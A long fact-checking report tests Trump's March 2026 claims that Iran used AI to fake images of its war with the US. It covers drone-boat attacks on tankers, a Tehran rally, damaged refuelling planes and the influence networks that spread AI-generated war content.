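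False videos of attacks on tankers were circulating. PolitiFact (2026) found that people had presented a video of a June 2025 collision between two tankers near the Strait of Hormuz as an Iranian strike on an American tanker. Lead Stories debunked that claim on 10 March, five days before Trump's post. This supports his general complaint about false war footage but not what he said about AI, because the collision was real and only the caption was false.

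Even if Trump had seen an AI-generated boat, that would not have proved that the boats did not exist, just as the fake backpack picture did not disprove the bombing in Minab.

### Whether anyone had seen the boats

On the plane Trump asked why nobody had seen the boats. By then Britain's maritime agency had publicly confirmed one attack by an unmanned boat, and video of another was online.

The first attack was on the MKD Vyom, in the Gulf of Oman on 1 March. Bryan-Low (2026) reported for Reuters that the boat struck the ship just above the waterline and caused an explosion and fire in the engine room. Airwars named the crew member who died as Dixit Amritlal Solanki, aged 32. Oman's Maritime Security Centre also said that an unmanned boat had attacked the ship. The War Zone (2026), a defence news site, reported on 2 March that the British security firm Ambrey considered the boat Iranian.

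Three days after that attack, an explosion tore a hole in the hull of the Sonangol Namibe, a tanker at anchor in the northern Gulf. It took on water but did not catch fire, and nobody was hurt, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Bomb Boat Targeted Sonangol Tanker off Kuwait* (2026). The company said that a small vessel had struck the tanker. This time there is footage of the boat, which shows a small object shaped like a speedboat racing at the tanker's side and exploding on impact. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a defence think tank, and Robert Peters of Ambrey both told Bryan-Low that it appeared to be a naval drone.

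On 11 March Reuters could not determine who had carried out the two attacks. Peters believed Iran was behind the one on the Sonangol Namibe, partly because Iran had shown off naval drones at military displays. He said that, if confirmed, this would be the first known case of Iran itself using them against merchant ships. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen had done so before. By late March, in a report carried by Israel National News, Reuters stated as fact that Iran had attacked tankers with sea drones at least twice since the war began.

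Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) dates known Iranian work on unmanned boats to at least 2012, when researchers at a Tehran university presented a fast prototype called Ariana. Ariana could carry only about four kilograms, far too little to sink a tanker, but by 2023 Iran was displaying a growing range of unmanned craft.

### Whether American forces would have hit them

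Trump also argued that American forces would have hit the boats, as they had hit others. Hilotin did report, in *US strikes multiple Iranian naval vessels, mine-laying ships used to harass shipping*, that CENTCOM had destroyed 16 minelayers near the Strait of Hormuz. But the argument only works if the US military could find every Iranian boat. A speedboat is easier to hide than a warship, and the tankers off Basra were at the opposite end of the Gulf from the strait.

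The military had not claimed to have removed the threat. General Caine told reporters on 13 March that the Iranian navy was "combat ineffective" but that Iran could still harm commercial shipping, according to the transcript from Iran Watch. His opening remarks covered minelayers and missiles but not drone boats. Meanwhile, the US Navy was turning down almost daily requests from shipping companies for escorts because it considered the risk of attack too high. On the day of Trump's post, JMIC listed unmanned boats among the most credible dangers of the next 24 to 48 hours, along with attacks on ships doing transfers at anchor.

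Trump had made much the same point a few minutes earlier on the plane. According to the transcript from Senate Democrats, he said Iran did not need its military to disrupt the strait, and that "a few people dropping mines here and there" would be enough. By that reasoning, a few people could also get through with explosive boats.

Iran was still sending out small boats weeks later. On 4 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the Revolutionary Guards had launched missiles, drones and small boats at ships under American protection, and that his forces had sunk six of the boats, according to the Washington Examiner's *US sinks six Iranian small boats as conflict heats up* (2026). He did not say they were unmanned, so they may have had crews.

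The clearest American statement came on 29 November, when CENTCOM announced that it had struck an unmanned surface vessel of the Revolutionary Guards, which it suspected of laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. It released a video of the boat moments before its destruction. The strike doesn't settle what hit the tankers off Basra, because a minelayer is not a "kamikaze boat". But the US military was now saying that Iran had unmanned boats at sea, eight months after Trump had cited the lack of such strikes as a reason to think that the explosive ones were fake.

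## The Tehran rally and the damaged refuelling planes

Trump's other two complaints have less to do with fake images. He said that AI had generated an entire rally in Tehran, but reporters and photographers from several organisations covered a real one on 9 March. He also accused *The Wall Street Journal* of reporting that the refuelling planes had been destroyed. The paper, relying on American officials, had reported damage and repairs.

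### Which rally Trump meant

In the transcript from Senate Democrats, Trump placed the rally "three days ago, four days ago", which would be 11 or 12 March. The gathering that best fits his description took place on the afternoon of Monday 9 March, when crowds came to Enghelab Square in central Tehran to pledge allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei, whom the Assembly of Experts had just appointed supreme leader. Cai mentions several pro-government demonstrations since the start of the war, so Trump may have meant a later one.

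The date Trump gave fits the argument about the rally better than the rally itself. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that *The New York Times* defended its photograph of the square against accusations of AI manipulation on 11 March, four days before he spoke. Trump also referred to the rally as one "that they said was fake", so he had probably heard such an accusation. These are only hints from a rambling answer, in which he did not identify a picture or the person who told him it was fake. If he meant a later rally, the photographs of 9 March do not disprove his claim, but he gave no evidence that the later rally was fake.

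### The crowd in Enghelab Square

*Crowds rally to pledge allegiance to Iran's new leader* (2026), a report from the square by the French news agency AFP, describes people chanting "Death to America" and the new leader's name, women in black chadors with children in pushchairs, and many clerics in turbans, while loudspeakers played the national anthem. There were armoured vehicles nearby and security personnel on the surrounding rooftops.

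Photographs of the rally also come from several sources. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) published AFP pictures of demonstrators with flags, a woman with a portrait of the new leader, and security forces on guard. DeCamp (2026), in *Iranians Hold Massive Rally in Tehran*, used a picture that Majid Asgaripour took for WANA, an Iranian agency, and that Reuters distributed. Arash Khamooshi took the one in *The New York Times*.

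It is much simpler to conclude that a crowd gathered than that AI generated the whole event. For AI to have generated it, AFP's reporters would have had to invent what they saw and heard, and photographers for three organisations would have had to supply fake pictures of the same gathering on the same day.

Pictures of the rally were harder to check independently than they would have been in most capitals. Iran's internet connectivity had been at about 1% of its ordinary level since 28 February, according to anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*. Both work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence. With the internet down, few people in the square could post their own pictures, so most of the public record comes from professional journalists and state media. The shortage of independent pictures may be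 one reason doubts lasted, but it isn't evidence that the published ones are fake.

### Where the figure of 250,000 might come from

Nobody has found the source of Trump's number. AFP's journalists put the crowd at "thousands", according to Dawn's *Thousands gather at Tehran’s Enghelab Square to pledge allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026). The organisers had asked people to gather at 3 p.m., and Dawn published its item at 3:22 p.m. Tehran time, so the crowd may have grown a good deal afterwards.

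Iranian state media gave a much larger number, saying that hundreds of thousands of people had joined organised rallies that Monday, according to a report by the German news agency dpa in MIA's *Mass rallies in Iran pledge loyalty to new supreme leader* (2026). This is the closest known match for Trump's figure, but it refers to more than one rally. Somebody may have turned a claimed total for several places into the size of one crowd.

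Even at four people to the square metre, which is tightly packed, a crowd of 250,000 would cover 62,500 square metres, or almost nine football pitches. It would have had to fill long stretches of the surrounding streets as well as the square. Trump said that the event "never took place", but he would have had a fairly strong case if he had said only that the number was too high, although no Western outlet is known to have used it.

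### A full square and an unpopular government

The state organised the rally. *Iran prepares for inauguration of Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Propagation Coordination Council announced the time and place in advance. None of the reports establishes how many people came because they wanted to and how many because they were expected to. In either case, the people in the pictures were there, so the state's role does not make the rally fake.

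Trump's only argument against the rally was that Iranians hate their leaders too much to attend one. There is good evidence for the hatred. The Revolutionary Guards killed at least 7,000 people during the protests that began in December 2025, according to OPB's *Dayslong funeral for slain Supreme Leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei begins in Tehran* (2026). Trump's own figure of 32,000 is more than four times as high, and he dated the killings to "a week ago and two weeks ago", whereas anlen and Alimardani place the massacres in January. OPB's number is a minimum, so the toll could be higher, but even 7,000 deaths would give many Iranians enough reason to hate the government.

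The government's unpopularity bears on whether the rally reflected popular support, but it is a weak reason to doubt the size of the crowd and almost no reason to doubt that there was one. Even 250,000 people would be less than 3% of Tehran's roughly nine million inhabitants, and the government could find that many supporters even if most of the city detested it.

Trump had also just said that opponents of the government were not on the streets because it had threatened to shoot them. If he is right, only people who support the government, or are willing to look as if they do, can safely gather in Tehran. One would then expect pictures of pro-government crowds and none of protests, however unpopular the government was.

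For the same reason, the crowd is poor evidence that Iranians in general wanted Mojtaba Khamenei. In February, a few weeks after the killings, thousands marched in Tehran for the anniversary of the 1979 revolution. Critics said such rallies were meant to project unity in a deeply divided country, according to DW's *Iran* (2026). The March gathering does show that the state could still bring supporters out during a bombing campaign.

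Trump also complained, more reasonably, that the media "built it up like they have great support". That would be a fair criticism of any report that treated a state-organised crowd as a measure of national opinion, even if the pictures were real.

### The accusation against the *Times* photograph

The best-known attack on a picture of the rally came the same day, from an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI), which describes a scientist based in Australia as one of its founders. It said the *Times* photograph was "manufactured" and "fabricated", citing a uniform grain across the crowd, oddly clean areas around a fountain, and flags so evenly spread that they might have been copied and pasted. The first post in the thread drew more than 600,000 views.

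ERFI's main evidence was an Error Level Analysis. This technique saves a compressed image again and maps how much each part changes. A pasted-in patch may change by a different amount from its surroundings and so stand out on the map. The method needs a file as close as possible to the original, because each round of compression leaves its own traces.

ERFI had instead used a screenshot of an Instagram post, with parts of the app still visible around the picture. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) called such a test image "basically useless". ERFI also posted a "normal map", a tool from 3D graphics that turns the light and dark areas of a flat photograph into coloured patterns. As anlen and Alimardani explain, it cannot detect AI generation.

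The *Times* replied that Khamooshi had taken a genuine photograph on 9 March and that ERFI had misread the effects of ordinary image compression. The paper had an interest in defending itself, but Tuquero also found the image authentic, and the AFP and WANA pictures support that conclusion. ERFI later deleted the posts that called the photograph fabricated. By then, several conservative commentators, including the radio host Mark Levin, had spread the accusation or similar ones. Some accounts said the picture dated from 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone fabricated it in 2026.

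People made fakes about the new leader at the time, but those that fact-checkers identified do not support Trump's claim. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Iranian Crowd Cheering For Cardboard Cutout*, examined a clip in which a crowd cheers a cardboard figure of Mojtaba Khamenei. In the original video, the crowd cheers a framed photograph. A detection tool gave a 73.5% likelihood that AI had generated the clip, which is modest evidence, but the original video is conclusive. The X user who posted the fake on 10 March joked that Khamenei "couldn't turn up". It ridiculed the new leader, so it is unlikely to have been propaganda for his government.

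In another case, AI appears to have removed the people around Mojtaba Khamenei from a profile photograph. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, examined the image, which carried the watermark of Google's AI tools. It seemed to come from a picture taken years earlier at a pro-government rally, according to NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports*.

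Suspicion of crowd pictures from Iran was still reasonable in March. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes AI-generated pictures that reached newsrooms through an agency called SalamPix, including a supposed photograph of protests in Iran. But the pictures of the 9 March rally carry other credits, and no fact-checker is known to have found that any news photograph of the rally was generated or altered.

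### What the *Journal* reported about the planes

On Friday 13 March, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing two US officials, that an Iranian missile strike in recent days had damaged five American refuelling planes on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *Five US Air Force refueling planes hit in Iranian strike* (2026), the planes were "damaged but not fully destroyed", crews were repairing them, and nobody had died in the strike. Defense News' *Iran missile strike damages five KC-135 tankers in Saudi Arabia, officials say* (2026) adds that the military expected the planes to return to service.

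Reuters (2026) reported that Trump first responded on Saturday 14 March, a day before his post about AI. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker has the full text. He described the damage twice more on 15 March, and his accounts of the damage and of what the press had reported changed slightly each time.

| | Four of the planes | The fifth plane | What Trump said the press had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
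| *Journal*, 13 March | Damaged, under repair | Damaged, under repair | – |
| Trump's post, 14 March | "Virtually no damage", back in service | "Slightly more damage", flying again shortly | "Struck down", "destroyed", "of no further use" |
| Trump's post, 15 March | In service | Flying again soon | "Struck down and badly damaged" |
| Trump on Air Force One, 15 March | "Literally were not damaged" | "Slight damage", flying again soon | "Essentially destroyed" |

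Neither Trump nor the *Journal* said that Iran had destroyed any of the five planes, so they agreed on the question he was angriest about. He may have seen the word "destroyed" elsewhere, since one X post that The Aviationist (2026) reproduced said the five had "either been damaged or destroyed". The US had also lost a different tanker on 12 March, when two collided over western Iraq and all six people aboard one were killed. The military ruled out enemy fire as the cause. Dawn's *Five US Air Force refueling aircraft were struck and damaged* (2026) reported that at least seven American tankers had been damaged or destroyed in the war by then, including the two that collided.

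Trump's Saturday post is fairly close to the *Journal*'s account. "Virtually no damage" implies that there was some, and a newspaper can call a plane damaged without saying how badly. He accepted that Iran had hit the base but denied that the planes were "struck". He may have meant that a missile landed nearby and threw fragments at them. The *Journal* reported that crews were repairing all five planes on Friday, while Trump said four were back in service on Saturday. These claims could both be true if the repairs were small. Otherwise, the two accounts disagree about how serious the damage was.

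His remark about the planes is harder to reconcile with the report or with his own earlier words. He said that four of the five planes reported as damaged "literally were not damaged", but a day earlier he had said those four had a little damage.

Neither side offered the public much evidence. Trump gave no source, and the *Journal*'s two officials were anonymous. CENTCOM declined to comment. It had denied within a day that the Abraham Lincoln was hit, so its silence on the tankers is weak evidence for the *Journal*'s report, though armed forces often refuse to discuss damage. The Aviationist noted that online flight trackers showed several tankers flying missions from the base after the strike. That fits Trump's claim that planes were back in service, but it doesn't show that these were the planes that had been hit.

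### A report based on sources and a fake picture

On Air Force One, Trump included the *Journal*'s story in his answer about Iran's use of AI. But a sourced report can be wrong in different ways from a fabricated image, so people have to check the two differently.

People believe an image because it seems to be a direct record of an event. An image generated by a model records nothing, so it is worthless as evidence even if the event it depicts happened. Fact-checkers can often establish that an image is AI-generated by examining the file or an earlier copy, without knowing anything about the war.

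The *Journal*'s article relied on testimony from the two officials, so its value depends on whether they were in a position to know, whether they told the truth, and whether the reporters understood them. The report could be wrong about all five planes even if nobody fabricated anything. Watermarks and detection tools cannot test such a report. Checking it requires repair records, photographs of the aircraft, other witnesses or an official account.

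The *Journal* attributed the information to American officials, and Trump offered no evidence that it came from Tehran. If the officials exaggerated, the problem would be leaks within his own government.

After the *Journal* published its story about the strike, Iranian media circulated real but old photographs of damaged KC-135s as if they showed the result. Tal Hagin, an Israeli open-source analyst, traced the photographs to 1999, according to The Aviationist.

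### What later emerged about damage to American bases

Iran hit Prince Sultan Air Base again on 27 March. A US official confirmed that a missile and drones had wounded several service members and damaged several refuelling planes, according to PBS's *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base*. The *Journal* was the first to report the strike. The confirmation shows that Iranian missiles could reach the tankers there and damage several at once, though it does not prove that the newspaper's 13 March story was accurate in every detail.

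Over the following months, other news organisations found that the damage to American bases went far beyond a few planes. NBC News reported in April that it was "far worse" than the public had known. On 6 May *The Washington Post* reported that satellite images showed at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites in the region, including hangars, barracks, fuel depots, aircraft, and radar and air defence systems. The *Post* also reported that commanders had moved most personnel out of some bases because they had become too dangerous.

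In November the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites and damaged hundreds of buildings in eight countries. Willis (2026) summarised those findings in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*, an article about an AI-generated clip of praying soldiers that Trump posted on the day of the broadcast. Willis also cited Pentagon figures of 23 American troops dead and more than 800 wounded since February.

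The *Post* and CBS totals are not directly comparable, because the *Post* counted individual structures and equipment at military sites, while CBS, six months later, counted sites and buildings, including diplomatic ones. Neither total shows how badly Iran damaged the five tankers in March. But both weaken the general impression Trump gave in his 15 March post that reports of Iranian hits were mostly invented.

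### The missing satellite pictures

These findings took so long partly because satellite companies held back their images. Planet Labs, one of the main commercial suppliers, lengthened its delay for pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The US government had pressed Planet and a second company, Vantor, to delay or withhold images of the war zone. This makes military sense because Iran could use them to see what it had hit and aim its next strike.

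But the delay also kept journalists from checking what either government said. With a two-week delay, a picture of the base taken just after the first strike on the tankers would not have become public until near the end of March, long after Trump had called the *Journal*'s report false. Until then, readers had to decide whether to believe two unnamed officials or the president.

Even a prompt satellite image might not have settled the dispute. Images of the base appeared online after the strike of 27 March. Earlier images had shown several tankers parked close together in the open, and a heat signature in the new ones may have come from flames and hot smoke. But the resolution was too low to confirm damage to any aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack on Prince Sultan Air Base Reportedly Struck U.S. KC-135s* (2026). A sharper image could show a burnt-out plane, but Trump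 and the *Journal* agreed that none of the first five tankers had burnt out. They disagreed about lighter damage, and satellite images can fail to show fragment holes or a damaged engine part.

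## Who made and spread the fakes

Iranian official and state-controlled accounts posted at least two AI-generated pictures of the war, and a covert network tied to the Revolutionary Guards promoted Iran's side. This partly supports Trump's claim that Iran made or spread the fakes. But nobody has publicly traced the burning-carrier videos to Tehran, and the social media platform X traced one batch of AI war videos to a man in Pakistan.

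### How investigators trace a fake to a government

Investigators can often find out who spread a picture without learning who made it or on whose behalf. A watermark can tie a picture to Google's AI tools without revealing who used them.

People who run influence operations hide behind false names, so investigators have to work from clues, some of them technical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes the public account information for "Ervin B. Hoskins", a supposed American freelance writer. X listed his account as connected through a "West Asia android app", while Instagram placed his account in Iran. The Instagram listing is much more useful, because West Asia covers many countries. Operators know about such clues and try to hide them. A network that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed in August sent all its traffic through services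 in the United States and Canada, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

Behaviour also offers clues, since accounts that repeatedly push the same posts may have the same operator. Meta found another Iranian network through such coordinated behaviour and through links to operations it had already identified, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). A link to an older operation is good evidence if the earlier attribution was right, but any mistake in that attribution carries over to the new one.

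The content of an account's posts is the weakest clue to who runs it. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* that earlier research found likely Iranian accounts concentrate on anti-Israel, pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump themes. Many people with no connection to Iran hold the same views, so researchers can use these themes to choose which accounts to examine, but not to identify who is behind them.

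Several weak clues together can justify suspicion. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined two posts from accounts whose usernames contained a code associated with a pro-Iranian hacking group. Both accounts were less than two months old when they posted. In *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case*, the Board concluded only that the posts "could be part of an online influence operation".

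Even a confident attribution may not establish who gave the orders. In an earlier report, the Clemson Media Forensics Hub, a research group at Clemson University in South Carolina, concluded that accounts whose owners posed as British citizens were run "by or on behalf of" the Revolutionary Guards. That wording could describe either Guards officers or a private contractor.

### Pictures from an embassy and a state newspaper

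The strongest evidence against Iran is the picture of the bloodied backpack, which Iran's embassy in Austria posted under its own name on 28 February, the day of the Minab bombing. The post shows that an arm of the Iranian state presented an AI-generated picture as a record of a real event, but not that the embassy made the picture or knew it was AI-generated. If the staff did not know, they were spreading misinformation rather than disinformation.

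Iran could make its case about the school strike in Minab without fakes. On 7 March Trump told reporters that Iran had hit the school because its weapons were so inaccurate. Four days later *The New York Times* reported that an ongoing American military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that the weapon was a Tomahawk missile.

Others spread false material that blamed Iran for the strike. X users posted screenshots from a Telegram channel called Radio Gilan, in which the Revolutionary Guards supposedly admitted hitting the school by mistake. The fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes found that the channel was not official and that neither the Iranian government nor its media had made such an admission. Another post showed a photograph of an Iranian missile supposedly misfiring towards the school, but the photograph was not from Minab. These fakes hurt Iran, so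 it is unlikely to have been behind them.

Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS told Tuquero that the Iranian government had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery". She said its account of the war depends on presenting the nation as "oppressed yet militarily victorious". The backpack fits the claim of oppression, and pictures of wrecked American bases fit the claim of victory.

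The *Tehran Times* posted a fake picture of a radar in Qatar on 28 February. BBC Verify and *The Guardian* reported that the newspaper posted an AI-generated picture on 1 March showing damage to the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.

It is unclear whether these are two pictures or one. The places differ, but a picture of the base in Bahrain with a caption about Qatar would fit both descriptions. Time zones could explain the one-day difference in dates. Without a comparison of the posts, it is safer to count one confirmed fake than two.

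Iran had hit the headquarters in Bahrain on 28 February, but the picture showed more damage than the strike had caused.

The case against the government is slightly weaker here than with the backpack, because the state controls the *Tehran Times* but officials may not have ordered or approved each post. Still, it is fair to hold a government responsible for what its own newspaper presents as fact.

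### Covert networks before and during the war

Iran has run fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter since 2010, according to Tuquero. It began building the staff for this after the 2009 protests, when many Iranians organised online. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told her that the operators create accounts by hand, work their way into particular online communities, and later use the influence they gain there to push Iran's agenda.

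In the network that Linvill's group exposed on 11 March, Murray and Linvill (2026) counted at least 62 accounts affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards (*From Texas to Tehran*). One set posted in Spanish and the other in English. Most of the accounts were less than a year old, but some dated from December 2023, according to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*. Those on X produced 59,403 original posts, The Jerusalem Post reported.

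Ella Murray said in Euronews' *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* that after the war began, the accounts "completely pivoted" to pro-Iranian footage of strikes on Israel, Saudi Arabia and other places. This is the closest known connection between a covert Iranian network and images of the fighting. But Iran did strike Israel and Saudi Arabia, so the footage could have been genuine. Murray's remark does not indicate how much of it, if any, was AI-generated, although the accounts were certainly deceptive about who was posting.

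On the same day, Meta announced that it had removed a network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Facebook pages linked to Iran. The operators gave their characters detailed life stories and AI-generated profile photographs. The characters included an American political scientist, a women's rights activist and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes two tiers of accounts, "creators" that published the messages and "amplifiers" that spread them.

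Meta announced the removal during the war, but it had found and disrupted the network in the last quarter of 2025. Those accounts therefore cannot have spread pictures of the war, which began on 28 February, on Facebook or Instagram. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram characters, but real users hardly engaged with them.

Four days before Trump's post, Meta said that it had not yet seen significant new influence campaigns tied to the war. This is some evidence against a vast Iranian operation, because Meta can see technical data that outsiders cannot. But the statement covers only Meta's platforms in the first eleven days of the war, and many of the best-known fakes spread on X. David Agranovich, who leads Meta's work against such campaigns, told reporters that operators often need time to change their messages and build new accounts.

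Meta's statement was about new campaigns, so it doesn't contradict the Clemson researchers' finding that an existing network, with some accounts on Instagram, had switched to posting about the war.

The same Meta report covered a second, larger Iranian network of 367 Facebook accounts, three pages and 360 Instagram accounts (Novruz, 2026, *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*). The title names Azerbaijan as the target, while Meta describes the targets as Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany, but in either case the audience was not American.

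In August, Meta removed a third network, made up of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, and used AI to make some of their memes. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, nearly twice as many as had followed the much larger network of 2025. Axios reported that the memes attacked Republicans and dealt with immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but its report did not mention fake battle footage.

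### Journalists who did not exist

On 8 October OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described an Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. This operation was closer to what Trump had alleged because it involved news outlets. The operators invented seven Western journalists and offered their articles to editors around the world. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, most of them concerned with international affairs.

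The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They used it to improve long articles, draft letters to editors and write internal reports, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the articles, but reporters found some by searching for the bylines. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* lists articles in *International Policy Digest*, *Eurasia Review* and the American site *Common Dreams*, among others. NPR also found articles in Middle East Monitor in Britain and in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

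Articles placed in real outlets spread further than posted comments. OpenAI rated the articles at four and the comments at two on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, although follower counts do not show how many people read a given article.

The operators posted the comments in Persian and English, often within minutes of one another. They sent more than two dozen series of hostile Persian replies to Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Few people responded, and many of the likes came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI called the operators' measure of success misleading, because their internal reports counted views of the posts they had commented on rather than views of their comments.

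A contractor who wanted to impress a client would have reason to pad the figures. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm running "a for-hire influence campaign", but it could not identify the firm or a client. The subject matter makes the Iranian state an obvious suspect, though it doesn't show who paid. The blackout adds to the suspicion without settling the question, because anyone working online from Iran in March needed either permission or a way around the restrictions.

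The operation was probably active in March. OpenAI dated the first article to July 2025 and found that articles became more frequent after the war began, though the published accounts do not give monthly figures. One of the false names, "Michael Harrison", also appeared in the Iranian campaign that Meta announced in March, which suggests that the two operations shared staff or a supplier.

However, the operation involved written articles, and OpenAI did not connect it with the carrier, the boats or the Tehran rally. OpenAI disclosed the operation almost seven months after Trump's post, so it cannot have been his evidence. The findings support the broader claim that people in Iran used AI to influence foreign readers during the war, but not the claim that people there generated the images Trump complained about.

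The articles also were not necessarily false. *The Jerusalem Post* called them "hoaxes" in its headline, but the example it described in most detail was about political insecurity in Israel. A slanted article can be factually accurate and still deceive readers about who wrote it and why.

The covert operations differ in size and purpose, and also in how closely investigators have tied them to the Iranian state.

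| Operation | Size | Main material | Stated link to Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson, March 2026 | At least 62 accounts | Divisive politics, then pro-Iranian war posts | Affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Meta, removed late 2025 | 302 accounts, 2 pages | Criticism of Israel and US policy | Linked to Iran |
| Meta, announced March 2026 | 727 accounts, 3 pages | Messages to Azerbaijanis | Linked to Iran |
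| Meta, August 2026 | 35 accounts | Memes about American politics | Run by people based in Iran |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 7 false journalists, almost 100 articles | Articles on the US and Iran | Accounts originated in Iran, client unknown |

### Fakes for money

Many people had a financial reason, unrelated to Iran, to make fake war videos. X pays some users according to the attention their posts attract, and a dramatic clip of a burning city can attract a lot. BBC Verify reported on 7 March that AI-generated videos of the war were surging as creators tried to make money from them. One that showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire had tens of millions of views. Another, posted on 2 March, showed an Iranian aircraft confronting an American naval vessel and passed seven million views, though view counts do not identify who made the videos.

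Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said X had identified a man in Pakistan who had hacked 31 accounts and used them to post AI-generated war videos. The man had changed their usernames to "Iran War Monitor" or similar names on 27 February, the day before the war began. Readers who saw the same story on several of these accounts could have mistaken them for independent sources.

Money is the most likely motive, though Bier's account does not prove it. Political motives also exist in Pakistan, where a domestic network made photorealistic AI videos to promote the central government, according to Meta's March report. But nobody has shown that the man with the 31 accounts worked for any government, and the usernames are not evidence that he worked for Iran.

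On 3 March X announced that it would suspend payments for 90 days to any account that shared AI-generated images of armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them. The rule gave people who posted for money a reason to label their videos, but it did not deter a government willing to spread propaganda at a loss. It also did not cover video-game clips or old footage with false captions, which accounted for many of the supposed pictures of the Abraham Lincoln.

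Some people who spread fakes were neither paid nor part of an operation. A former French ambassador to Israel, for instance, shared fake videos of missiles destroying Tel Aviv, and there is no reason to think he was working for Tehran.

Alimardani told Tuquero that it is hard to know why accounts use AI to spread the Iranian government's messages. Their owners could be genuine sympathisers or contractors. The videos may look the same, so attribution requires other evidence, such as payments, instructions or technical links between accounts.

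### How much of it came from Iran

Among major news organisations, the Associated Press gave Trump's claim the strongest support. In the headline of its 7 March report, it blamed state actors for "much of the visual misinformation about the Iran war". Visual misinformation includes old and edited footage as well as AI-generated images. Because the headline said only "much", a large share could also have come from other people.

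Two weeks later, Tuquero instead emphasised that Iran's influence operations could not account for the whole wave of misinformation, and that many of the accounts responsible had no known link to the government. Both descriptions can be true. Choosing between them would require knowing the share of false images that came from Iran, weighted by how many people saw them, and nobody has published that figure.

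The specialists also disagree less than their wording suggests. Emerson Brooking thinks outright fabrication is rare in Iran's covert operations. Murray and Linvill write that the covert accounts they exposed amplified "disinformation". Linvill sees it only occasionally in state media. Covert accounts may be more willing to spread falsehoods than state broadcasters, which must publish under their own names.

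Max Lesser's remark about false claims from India and Pakistan is somewhat credible because his think tank favours a hard line on Iran, so he had little reason to play down Iran's role. But he also said that Iranian fakes such as the supposedly downed F-35 of 2025 were meant to raise public confidence in the country's defences.

That suggests an audience at home as well as abroad. Alimardani said Iran's information operations most consistently target its own population during unrest. In 2021 she and Mona Elswah published a study of more than 9.3 million tweets linked to Iranian influence operations from 2008 to 2020. They found the main foreign target was the Arab world, not the United States. More than 86% of the Arabic tweets got no response, which is a reason not to judge an operation's effect by its size.

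Iranian groups have used AI in this way before, including to generate video. In December 2023 hackers backed by Iran broke into streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Britain and showed a broadcast about Palestinian casualties with an AI-generated newsreader. In 2024 a group that researchers call Storm-2035 ran four websites that posed as American news outlets, and some of the sites used AI to rewrite stories from real outlets. By June 2025 what was probably the same operation was using ChatGPT to write short comments in English and Spanish that appeared to come from residents of the target countries, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025).

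Trump was therefore right that Iran had added AI to an established practice. The known covert operations mostly used it for routine work such as profile pictures, memes, comments and better English. OpenAI wrote that the operators in its October report had "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian group write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Such help is useful to a propagandist, though less dramatic than the ability to fake a naval disaster.

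### The American offices that tracked foreign influence

The US government could have helped determine how much of the fake material Iran was responsible for. It can combine intelligence with information from private companies, whereas Meta mainly sees activity on its own platforms, OpenAI sees activity by its own users, and university researchers mostly see public posts. Trump cited no findings from such a combined analysis when he made his accusation.

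According to Tuquero, the Trump administration had also closed two of the offices that were supposed to track foreign influence operations, the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the FBI's task force on foreign malign influence. Trump himself had been a target in 2024, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards hacked his election campaign and tried to leak the stolen material to journalists.

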